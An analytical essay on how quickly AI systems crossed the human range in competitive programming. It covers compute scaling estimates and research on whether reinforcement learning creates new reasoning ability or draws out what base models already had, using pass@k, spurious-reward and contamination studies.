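In programming, the closest match to that later start is AlphaCode, DeepMind's system of February 2022. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimated its rank in ten Codeforces contests. On average it ranked slightly below the median, but the share of entrants who beat it varied from 21% in its best contest to 74% in its worst. OpenAI's system had beaten all the AtCoder finalists by August 2026 at the latest. In programming, AI therefore took about four and a half years to go from the level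 of a typical competitor to that of the best, compared with 21 years in chess. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* estimates that it took 18 years in limit poker, from a better-than-average program in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015.

The programming figure falls to a little over two years if the count starts from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. But GPT-4o, a general model, was a weaker contestant than AlphaCode had been two years earlier. AlphaCode was a specialised system that wrote huge numbers of programs for each problem. The shorter figure is therefore the time that one company's general models took to go from weak contestants to the best, with reinforcement learning added along the way, whereas AI Impacts measured the time that AI as a whole took on the other tasks.

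AlphaCode was also not at the bottom of the human range. Codex, an earlier model from OpenAI, could already write short working Python programs in 2021, which most adults can't do. The crossing took about five years if we count from Codex. AI Impacts' beginner in chess, who at least knows the rules and plays rated games, is perhaps not much higher in the human range than Codex was.

The end date of the crossing is also debatable. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts put the end of the chess crossing nine years later, when ratings had settled the matter, because winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. By that standard, the AtCoder finals are strong evidence but not quite enough, since OpenAI's system has no rating from many contests against the same people. The mathematical olympiad can't provide an end date because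 the best students also get full marks.

Even so, these doubts make the time for programming uncertain by a year or two, which is much less than the gap between programming and the board games.

### The climb in standard deviations

One way to measure how far the systems travelled, rather than how long they took, is to convert each system's percentile into standard deviations (SDs) from the median contestant. A system that does better than a fraction p of contestants is z SDs from the median, where z is the number that a fraction p of a standard normal distribution (a bell curve) lies below. The ratings and percentiles in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* convert as follows.

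| System | Percentile | SDs from the median | Gain in SDs | Gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11th | −1.23 | | |
| o1-preview | 62nd | +0.31 | 1.53 | 450 |
| o1 | 89th | +1.23 | 0.92 | 415 |
| o3, early version | 99.8th | +2.88 | 1.65 | 1,051 |

The total is about 4.1 SDs. OpenAI published o3's rating in February 2025, nine months after it released GPT-4o.

This calculation assumes that programming ability among Codeforces users follows a bell curve, but the ratings suggest that it doesn't. One SD corresponds to about 290 rating points between GPT-4o and o1-preview, but about 640 between o1 and o3. The best contestants are further ahead of the rest than a bell curve would predict, so converting ratings to SDs makes the top of the range look narrower than it does in rating points.

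The same is true of the remaining distance to the best human. If o3's estimated place in the top 200 also put it in the top 0.2%, there are about 100,000 active competitors. The best of 100,000 people on a bell curve is 4.3 SDs above the median, which would be only 1.4 SDs above o3. In rating points, the gap was almost 1,300, about two-thirds of the distance from GPT-4o to o3.

That last part took up to 18 months, so progress was slower near the top on either scale. These are the dates of tests, though, and a system may have been good enough some time before anyone entered it in a suitable contest. If Minaiev was right that OpenAI could not have solved most of the AtCoder problems six months earlier, that gap can't have been very long.

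Percentiles also depend on which users one counts. *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022) reports that AlphaCode's developers gave it a rating of 1238, within the top 28% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. OpenAI gave o1-preview a slightly higher rating, 1258, but put it only in the top 38%. The gap between these two percentiles is about 0.3 standard deviations. AlphaCode's average rank in the ten contests would put it lower still, a little below the median.

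A more serious problem is that Codeforces users are self-selected, so even the 11th percentile is far above the bottom of the general population. This affects the size of the climb as well as its starting point. Suppose, for illustration, that active Codeforces users are the best 1% of adults at programming. GPT-4o would then be 2.4 SDs above the median adult and o3 would be 4.1 above. The climb would be only 1.7 SDs, because both models would be in the far tail of the population. The 4.1-SD climb in the table is a distance among competitive programmers, so it does not represent about two-fifths of the whole human range.

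### How much computation one standard deviation costs

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published by Redwood Research in June 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how far AI moves through the human range for a given increase in effective compute. Epoch AI defines effective compute as the amount of training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. If a new method gets the same result with a third of the computation, a developer who keeps the old budget has three times as much effective compute.

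Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute moves AI up by about 1 standard deviation, or perhaps 1.2, within a profession. He was mainly interested in what would happen after AI had taken over AI research, and he assumed that the same tenfold increase would also make the models somewhat faster and cheaper to run. He attached "huge error bars" to the figure, which rests on several quite different comparisons.

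The most direct comparison is between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams with known human scores. GPT-4 was better by 0.5 standard deviations (SDs) on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE and 1.9 on AP calculus. Greenblatt thought that GPT-4 had between 10 and 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, which gives a little under 1 SD for each tenfold increase in effective compute. He also judged that o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about 1 SD better than the model before, both on Codeforces and on AIME.

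Two other comparisons gave higher numbers. In one, a version of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program that learned entirely by playing itself, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training. That is nearly 2 SDs for less than three times the computation, or about 4 SDs per factor of ten. But the program searched through possible moves while playing, and Greenblatt thought the figure might be closer to 1 SD per factor of ten without the search. He added that progress within a single training run can look misleadingly fast.

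The last comparison is with human brains. People whose brains are 1 SD (about 12%) larger score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. A brain would have to grow by 12% about twenty times to become ten times as large, so a factor of ten would be worth 20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs. This assumes that training computation grows in proportion to brain size. But a larger neural network normally also needs more training data, so ten times the computation can train a network only about three times as large, which halves the figure to 3 SDs. The correlation may also exaggerate the effect of size, because harmful mutations and ageing can both shrink brains and impair them in other ways. Greenblatt gave this evidence little weight, which seems right, because it extrapolates from a 12% difference to a tenfold one.

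The Codeforces figures support his claim about the o-series only roughly. The step from o1-preview to o1 was 0.92 SDs, close to 1, but the step from o1 to o3 was 1.65, and more training may not account for all of it. When OpenAI added its selection strategy to o1-ioi, the system rose from the 93rd percentile to the 98th, a gain of about 0.6 SDs with no further training. A scoring function also helped to choose o3's submissions. If this selection helped o3 as much and o1 had nothing similar, the gain from training would be about 1.1 SDs. The published account doesn't show whether both conditions hold.

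The amounts of computation are uncertain too. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much as o1, but the factor of ten between o1-preview and o1 is Greenblatt's guess. So only the step from o1 to o3 has a known increase in computation, and the size of that step in SDs depends on how much of the improvement is attributed to training.

Greenblatt also considered measuring progress by rank, with each tenfold increase in effective compute improving an AI's rank by a factor of 20. One such increase would take it from the level of the thousandth-best person in a profession to that of the fiftieth. Going from the median to the best in a field of two million people takes a little over four orders of magnitude of effective compute in the SD model and 4.6 in the rank model. The models differ more near the top, where going from thousandth to first takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude in the SD model and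 2.3 in the rank model.

On Codeforces, rank improved by a factor of about 3.5 from o1-preview to o1 and by a factor of 55 from o1 to o3. Greenblatt noted that the gains in SDs were much closer to each other. The comparison is a slightly unfair test of the rank model, because he meant it only for systems already in about the top quarter, which o1-preview was not. He still expected the rank model to do better near the top, because AI had historically taken longer to cross that part of the range than the SD model predicts. The slower progress after o3 fits this expectation, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computation went into that progress.

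### A short distance or fast travel

If Greenblatt is right that a gain of 1 SD requires about ten times as much effective compute, the 4.1 SDs between GPT-4o and o3 would require about four factors of ten. How many months that takes depends on how quickly developers can increase effective compute.

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate alone, the climb from GPT-4o to o3 would take almost seven years. Epoch AI also guesses that better algorithms and data are worth another tenfold a year, though this figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 2 to 50. Together, the two would increase effective compute 40-fold a year, and the climb would take about two and a half years. If effective compute instead grew tenfold every four months, the climb would take about 16 months.

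A quick crossing can therefore mean that the human range is narrow, or that AI improved unusually fast across a wide one. There is good evidence that AI developers were moving unusually fast between 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI, the tenfold increase in training compute from o1 to o3 took OpenAI only four months. That figure almost certainly covers only the compute used for reinforcement learning. The first version of o1 on OpenAI's chart had used about a ten-thousandth as much reinforcement learning compute as o3.

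Growth like this was affordable because reinforcement learning started as a small part of training costs. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million by Epoch AI's estimate, a fifth of the cost of training its base model, and for some other reasoning models the share was below 1%. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on this stage was enough for huge gains. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculates that if reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of the base model, spending ten times as much on it raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the base model's cost, an increase of about 9%.

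This makes "1 SD per factor of ten" hard to interpret, because the factor of ten can apply to different quantities. GPT-4 needed at least ten times the total effective compute of GPT-3.5 for an SD of progress. For an SD over o1, o3 needed ten times as much of only one input, which was small enough that total training compute hardly rose.

The first step, from GPT-4o to o1-preview, accounts for 1.5 of the 4.1 SDs, and it was a special case because OpenAI introduced the method at that step. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* describes the gain from GPT-4o to o1 as the result of a major algorithmic innovation, achieved without much more training computation. Developers can refine the method afterwards, but they can't repeat the gain that came from introducing it.

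Training is only part of the cost. Ord compared one of Anthropic's early reasoning models with its probable base model and found that most of the improvement came with chains of thought about 30 times longer, which users pay for every time they ask a question. Some of the progress looks cheap because its cost had, in effect, moved from training to running the model.

Those costs have also been falling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that in April 2025 an OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December a newer one needed 5 million. Each token was more expensive with the newer model, so the total cost fell less sharply, to about a third in eight months.

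### Whether the growth has slowed

A developer can't multiply a cost tenfold every few months once it is a large part of the budget. When o3 was new, Epoch AI analyzed how far reasoning models could scale and expected reinforcement learning to reach the scale of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that, it expected reinforcement learning to grow only as fast as training computation in general, about fourfold a year.

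In November 2025, Ord thought developers were close to using as much computation for reinforcement learning as for training the base model. A chart from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached that point. From there, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord estimated that developers had so far increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total training cost. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost about a millionfold, which nobody can pay for.

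Ord also argued that reinforcement learning gave poor returns. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep on these logarithmic charts, so its compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in test-time compute. He expected "another jump or two" in reasoning ability, after which further progress by this route would take much more compute.

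In its February 2026 article on inference costs, Epoch AI accepted much of this but thought the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure was thin, because Ord had read the slopes from a few points on charts without absolute numbers. Reinforcement learning had probably also become more efficient since o3, when it was so cheap that OpenAI had little reason to economise. In one comparison of training methods, at a much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as much as GRPO each time the computation was multiplied by the same factor.

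Research on smaller models gives some idea of what the curve looks like further out. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compares two formulas for a model's score R after an amount C of reinforcement learning. One is an S-shaped curve with a ceiling A:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here R₀ is the score at the start, C_mid is the amount of computation that brings the model halfway to the ceiling, and B sets how steep the climb is. The other has no ceiling, and adds the same amount for every doubling:

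R(C) = R₀ + b log(C / C_ref).

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that both curves fit the observed training very well, because the ceiling normally appears only beyond the range that most researchers can afford. Predictions from the fitted curves were reliable up to twice the computation in mathematics, and less reliable in programming. That range is too short to predict what happens after another factor of ten or a hundred, so these curves can't show how near the leading companies are to a ceiling.

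The companies also don't publish enough for anyone to check whether the growth has slowed as predicted. Epoch AI concluded that there is too little public data on computation after the base-model stage to work out a reliable trend. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry analysis from January 2026, Kourabi and Patel argued that increases in reinforcement learning were still producing major gains. Contest results kept improving until at least August 2026, well after Ord's warning, but more efficient training, better base models or more test-time compute could each explain that without rapid growth in reinforcement learning.

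### Did AI progress as a whole speed up?

If reasoning models sped up progress, the change should appear as a bend in measures that cover several years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a bend in four measures. The first is Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests. The second, the research organisation METR's time horizon, is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. The third combines several mathematics tests, and the fourth is WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks.

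To put different mathematics tests on one scale, Epoch AI assumed that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. This has the same form as the formula behind Codeforces ratings, with questions in the place of opponents. It allows a comparison between an old model that took only easy tests and a new one that took only hard ones, provided that enough models in between took both.

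Epoch AI then fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, tested the curve's predictions for the following six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This is a better test than checking which curve fits past data best, because a more flexible curve will nearly always fit more closely.

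Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best predictions overall came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test is much stronger evidence that progress sped up than of the exact shape of the curve. Epoch AI also pointed out that longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more test-time compute had all arrived within a few months of each other, so the data can't separate their effects.

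WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained for. The speed-up may therefore have been confined to the kinds of task that developers were working on, but WeirdML has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so a change in speed could have gone undetected. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

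A two- to threefold increase in speed is much less than the difference in crossing speed between programming and chess, so much of that difference must have other causes. Chess programs crossed the human range over decades when computers were slow and few people worked on the problem, whereas the companies behind the reasoning models could spend billions of dollars and start from base models that had already learned a great deal of mathematics and programming from human text.

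Base models have recently been improving faster as well. In late 2026, OpenAI published the loss, a measure of prediction error, for 13 of its base models on text from its own code, going back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

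Base models were improving slowly during the climb from GPT-4o to o3, so better base models can't account for much of it, which leaves more of the credit to reinforcement learning. By the time of OpenAI's victories at AtCoder, reinforcement learning was no longer the only part of the training that was improving quickly, though it may well have been essential to those victories too.

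## Whether the training created the ability or drew it out

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's contest score by teaching it to solve problems it could not solve before, or by making it reliable on problems it already solved once in fifty or a hundred attempts.

The answer affects estimates of how long models took to cross the human range. If base models could already write a winning solution occasionally, part of the improvement happened during pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, and ordinary scores didn't show it. The roughly two years between GPT-4o and the AtCoder finals would then be the time it took to make an existing ability dependable, and the whole crossing would have taken longer. Reinforcement learning would also run out of abilities to draw out unless base models kept improving.

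### Pass@k

Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers generate n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. Putting c/n in place of p gives a result that is too low on average. The standard estimator is

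1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one correct attempt. It is unbiased because each group is itself a fair sample of k attempts.

Suppose a model makes four attempts and one is correct. The four attempts form six pairs, three of which leave out the correct attempt, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Using p = 1/4 in the first formula would give only 0.44.

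Which of two models scores higher can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. For example, on a test of two problems, the base model might solve each one on 5% of attempts, while the trained model solves one on 90% of attempts and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's expected score is 45% and the base model's is 5%. With a hundred attempts, the base model's expected score rises to 99%, because a single correct attempt is enough, while the trained model's rises only to 50%.

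### Base models catch up when they get enough attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in many published models (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025). For mathematics, they compared base models with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. The six test sets ranged from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, to AIME 2024. They also compared models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

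The trained models did better with one attempt, in one case by nearly 30 percentage points on AIME 2024. But the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On Minerva, a test set with many physics problems, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

The trained models also solved very few problems that the base models had not. On AIME 2024, the base model with 7 billion parameters solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one batch of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

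In a controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model themselves and tested it on 821 competition problems that were not in the training set.

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the improvement at k = 1 and lowered the score at k = 256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps added about three points at k = 1 but lowered the score at k = 256 by more than four. With some other training algorithms, the model scored slightly above the base model at k = 256 after the first 150 steps. So the range of problems the model could solve stayed about the same early in training and clearly narrowed only later.

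The crossover can come much sooner than the tens or hundreds. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

| Attempts (k) | MATH-500, base | MATH-500, after GRPO | AIME 2025, base | AIME 2025, after GRPO |
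|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 16.0% | 19.1% |
| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% | 20.9% | 22.6% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% | 26.4% | 26.3% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 53.3% | 46.7% |

The base model moves ahead between 4 and 8 attempts on MATH-500 and between 8 and 16 on AIME 2025, though the final gap on AIME is only two problems out of 30.

Small models can also learn to solve new problems by imitating a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed well ahead of its base model as the number of attempts, k, grew. Reinforcement learning is more limited because it can only strengthen what the model has already written. But R1 itself learned by reinforcement learning, and the study did not test whether R1 could solve problems that its own base model could not.

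The useful question is how many attempts the base model would need to solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in twenty tries arguably has the ability already, while one that succeeds once in a billion doesn't in any sense that matters to a contestant. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that this kind of training can't produce an output whose initial probability was zero, so in the strictest sense the base model's abilities always set the limit. This limit matters little in practice, because a language model gives almost any text, including a correct proof, some tiny probability.

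### Lucky guesses and longer training

A correct AIME answer after many attempts may be luck. A program that guessed at random among the thousand possible answers would hit the right one on about 64% of problems with 1,024 guesses, and on about 23% with 256.

Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to check whether the base model had reached correct answers by luck. They found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and for five of six of the hardest AIME problems, with one further case unclear. Luck is less of a concern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance, and the base models caught up there too.

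Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a much larger scale. They counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought were right, and used a small reasoning model as the judge. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was less apparent on easier sets such as MATH-500, and training did not improve results on Minerva.

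They also explained how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose a fifth of the attempts use sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest use flawed reasoning, which does so 10% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.26. Sound attempts earn 0.64 more than this on average and flawed ones 0.16 less, so training favors sound reasoning even though nobody checks it. This explains how good reasoning becomes more common, but it assumes that the base model already reasons well sometimes.

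These results weaken the case that base models can already do everything reasoning models can, at least on AIME. However, they depend on a judge that is itself a reasoning model and might wrongly accept solutions written in its own style. To reduce errors, Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand and ran it several times on each solution.

Another reply is that most experiments stopped too early. The 2025 project ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) trained for more steps on a wider variety of tasks and periodically reset the reference model that limits how far the trained model can drift. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that the model kept gaining the ability to solve new problems on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar ones, but that progress levelled off on others. Extra steps made results worse in the controlled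 experiment by Yue and colleagues, so any benefit probably depends on the variety of tasks and the resets as well as the longer training.

### The studies of 2026

Most of the later evidence that training draws out existing ability comes from small tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training reasoning models, compared a base model with its trained version on 30 problems. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 20 and the trained model 19, and the trained model solved none of the ten that the base model had failed. The developers cancelled a longer training run because of this result, though they had not tried ProRL's recipe.

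*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) tracked a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Its single-attempt score rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta take the high starting pass@256 as proof that the model already had the knowledge. But the usual argument that training draws out existing ability relies on pass@256 staying level or falling, and here it rose. A model that starts at 94.5% also has little room to show new abilities.

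*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the losses. Training helps when the model's most common answer is right, but when the right answer is less common, training can suppress it. The model can then no longer solve a problem that it could have solved before training with more attempts. This evidence comes from one family of models.

The strongest counterargument is that falling pass@k can hide new abilities. Chen and colleagues point out that if a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its chance of success on each attempt is probably around 1/8, which makes pass@256 almost exactly 1. More training on that problem makes the model more reliable but can't raise pass@256. Most training goes to problems like this, and it narrows the range of solutions the model tries.

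They then tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult test sets. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt fails, so Chen and colleagues gave each wrong attempt a reward of −1, which made those attempts less likely and others more likely.

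A model trained with a refined version of their method solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model. On three other test sets, the method changed pass@256 by less than half a point. "Unsolvable" is too strong a word for the problems they tracked, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. These results are decent evidence that reinforcement learning can help a model solve problems it almost never solved before, but the gains are modest.

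Training with tools may further extend the range of problems a model can solve. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one.

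Those numbers are too small to settle much. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this favorable would occur about one time in nine. On a hundred mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the same model gained three and lost three. The setting is still relevant to contests, because a system that writes, runs and repairs a program also uses the result of one step to choose the next.

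### Random and wrong rewards

Some of the most surprising evidence that training drew out an existing ability came from experiments with useless rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct reward with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
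|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from it. The researchers traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It got 61% of those solutions right, but only 28% of the ones in ordinary prose. Training made code more common under every kind of reward, and with the useless rewards, the share of solutions containing code stayed at around 90% or more.

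Prompting alone produced about half of the gain. When the researchers made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose to 64.4% without any training.

Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of the clip in GRPO, which limits how far a token's probability can move in one batch. Without the clip, random pushes up and down should cancel out. Once the probability has fallen by 20%, the clip blocks further pushes down but still allows pushes up. Once it has risen by 20%, the reverse applies. A token that starts at 0.85 can't rise by 20%, since that would take it past 1, so the clip can block only downward pushes on it. Likely tokens therefore tend to become likelier. When Shao and colleagues removed the clip, the steady improvement disappeared and performance in separate runs rose or fell by chance.

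This also suggests why the trick failed on other families of models. It strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, and other models' tendencies were less useful. Several never wrote code for these problems. One version of OLMo2, from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote code 98% of the time but was right more often when it didn't. The Python prompt cut a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. OLMo2 models improved significantly only when the rewards were correct.

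Correct rewards had a different effect, even on Qwen. The share of solutions with code rose at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in prose. So the experiment shows that a change in habits alone can produce a large gain on MATH-500, but it doesn't show that correct rewards only change habits.

Researchers still dispute the explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes one group that thinks the clip's effect is too small to matter and has found gains from random rewards in other models too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards gave inconsistent results and sometimes did harm. Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test.

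### Leaked test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the problems without seeing the full question. It completed none of the problems in a set published after the model.

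To rule out memorization, the researchers trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers soon ruined the model's performance. With correct rewards, the model beat the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. That is some evidence of new ability, but 16 attempts is few, since base models often need dozens or hundreds to match trained ones.

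Memory and habit can both be part of the explanation. If a model has memorised an answer, the tokens of that answer are already likely, and clipping makes them even more likely. Format may explain some of the rest. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that scores on the same questions from a newer test improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that the model had only learned to present its answers properly.

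Leaked problems also complicate the comparison between base and trained models. When given 60% of the text of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed 20% of the problems from AIME 2024 but none from AIME 2025. Some of the base models' success on the 2024 exam after hundreds of attempts may therefore come from memory, which would make their abilities look broader than they are.

Contests held after a model's training cut-off rule out the most direct form of contamination, because the exact problems can't be in the training data. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which came after the model's cut-off, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Leaked questions can't explain the 2026 IMO and AtCoder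 results for the same reason.

A model may solve even a new problem by recalling a method that worked on a similar old one. Human contestants also prepare largely by learning methods from old problems, so this is a weak objection to comparing them with models. Results on a new contest also cannot show whether a model acquired its methods in pretraining or through reinforcement learning.

### How much came from longer answers

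Toby Ord divides the gains differently, into those from better answers of the same length and those from the extra computation used for longer answers (test-time compute). In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and looked at how far below the line the older model's score fell. He treated that gap as the gain at equal length and attributed the rest of the improvement to test-time compute.

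| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest level of MATH | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| A practice version of AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord concedes that a straight line can't be right near 100% and that he examined only one pair of models. If Sonnet 3.7 started from a better base model than he assumed, reinforcement learning would have contributed even less. The comparison also doesn't cover later generations of reasoning models, where more training might change the result.

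As Ord says, reinforcement learning enables a model to make good use of a long answer, so the figures don't show that the training did little. GPT-4o's poor results from voting over many short answers suggest that the extra tokens would have been largely wasted without the training, so the contributions of training and longer answers multiply more than they add. OpenAI's scaling charts for o1 can't separate the two either, because, as Forethought notes, simply making more attempts also produces a nearly straight line on such a chart.

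Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that cost should be measured against what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose one model spends $1 on a job worth $100, and its successor spends $10 on a job worth $1,000. The successor uses ten times as much computation, but its cost is still 1% of a person's. Only a rise in that percentage would count as using more test-time compute to get better performance. This is a good reply for long tasks in general, but it is weaker against Ord's figures, because both of his models took the same tests.

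Falling costs are a more practical answer. *Scaling inference*, an early essay on test-time compute, estimated that the cost of running models was falling about tenfold a year. At that rate, the longest answers in Ord's comparison, at 30 times the original length, would cost no more than the originals after about a year and a half. At the slower rate Epoch AI found for FrontierMath, this would take about two years. Neither figure measures the cost per solved contest problem, but a run with a perfect score at IMO 2026 cost only a few dollars.

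This undermines the idea that longer answers will always be a burden. Developers can also train a smaller model on a larger one's long solutions, as DeepSeek did with R1, so the computation used to produce those solutions also contributes to training. None of this changes Ord's account of where the first gains came from, and anyone who wants the next improvement from longer answers must multiply their length again.

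### What small open models can show about the leading systems

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Size may matter a lot, since DeepSeek's early attempts at this kind of training failed on its smallest models.

The training was also short. In their controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues generated about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of the 5.3 million used to train R1-Zero. Shao and colleagues limited their conclusion to the amounts of computation typical of open research. Chen and colleagues capped answers at 4,096 tokens, less than half R1's average on contest problems, so their experiments excluded the long reasoning that accounts for much of what reinforcement learning has added.

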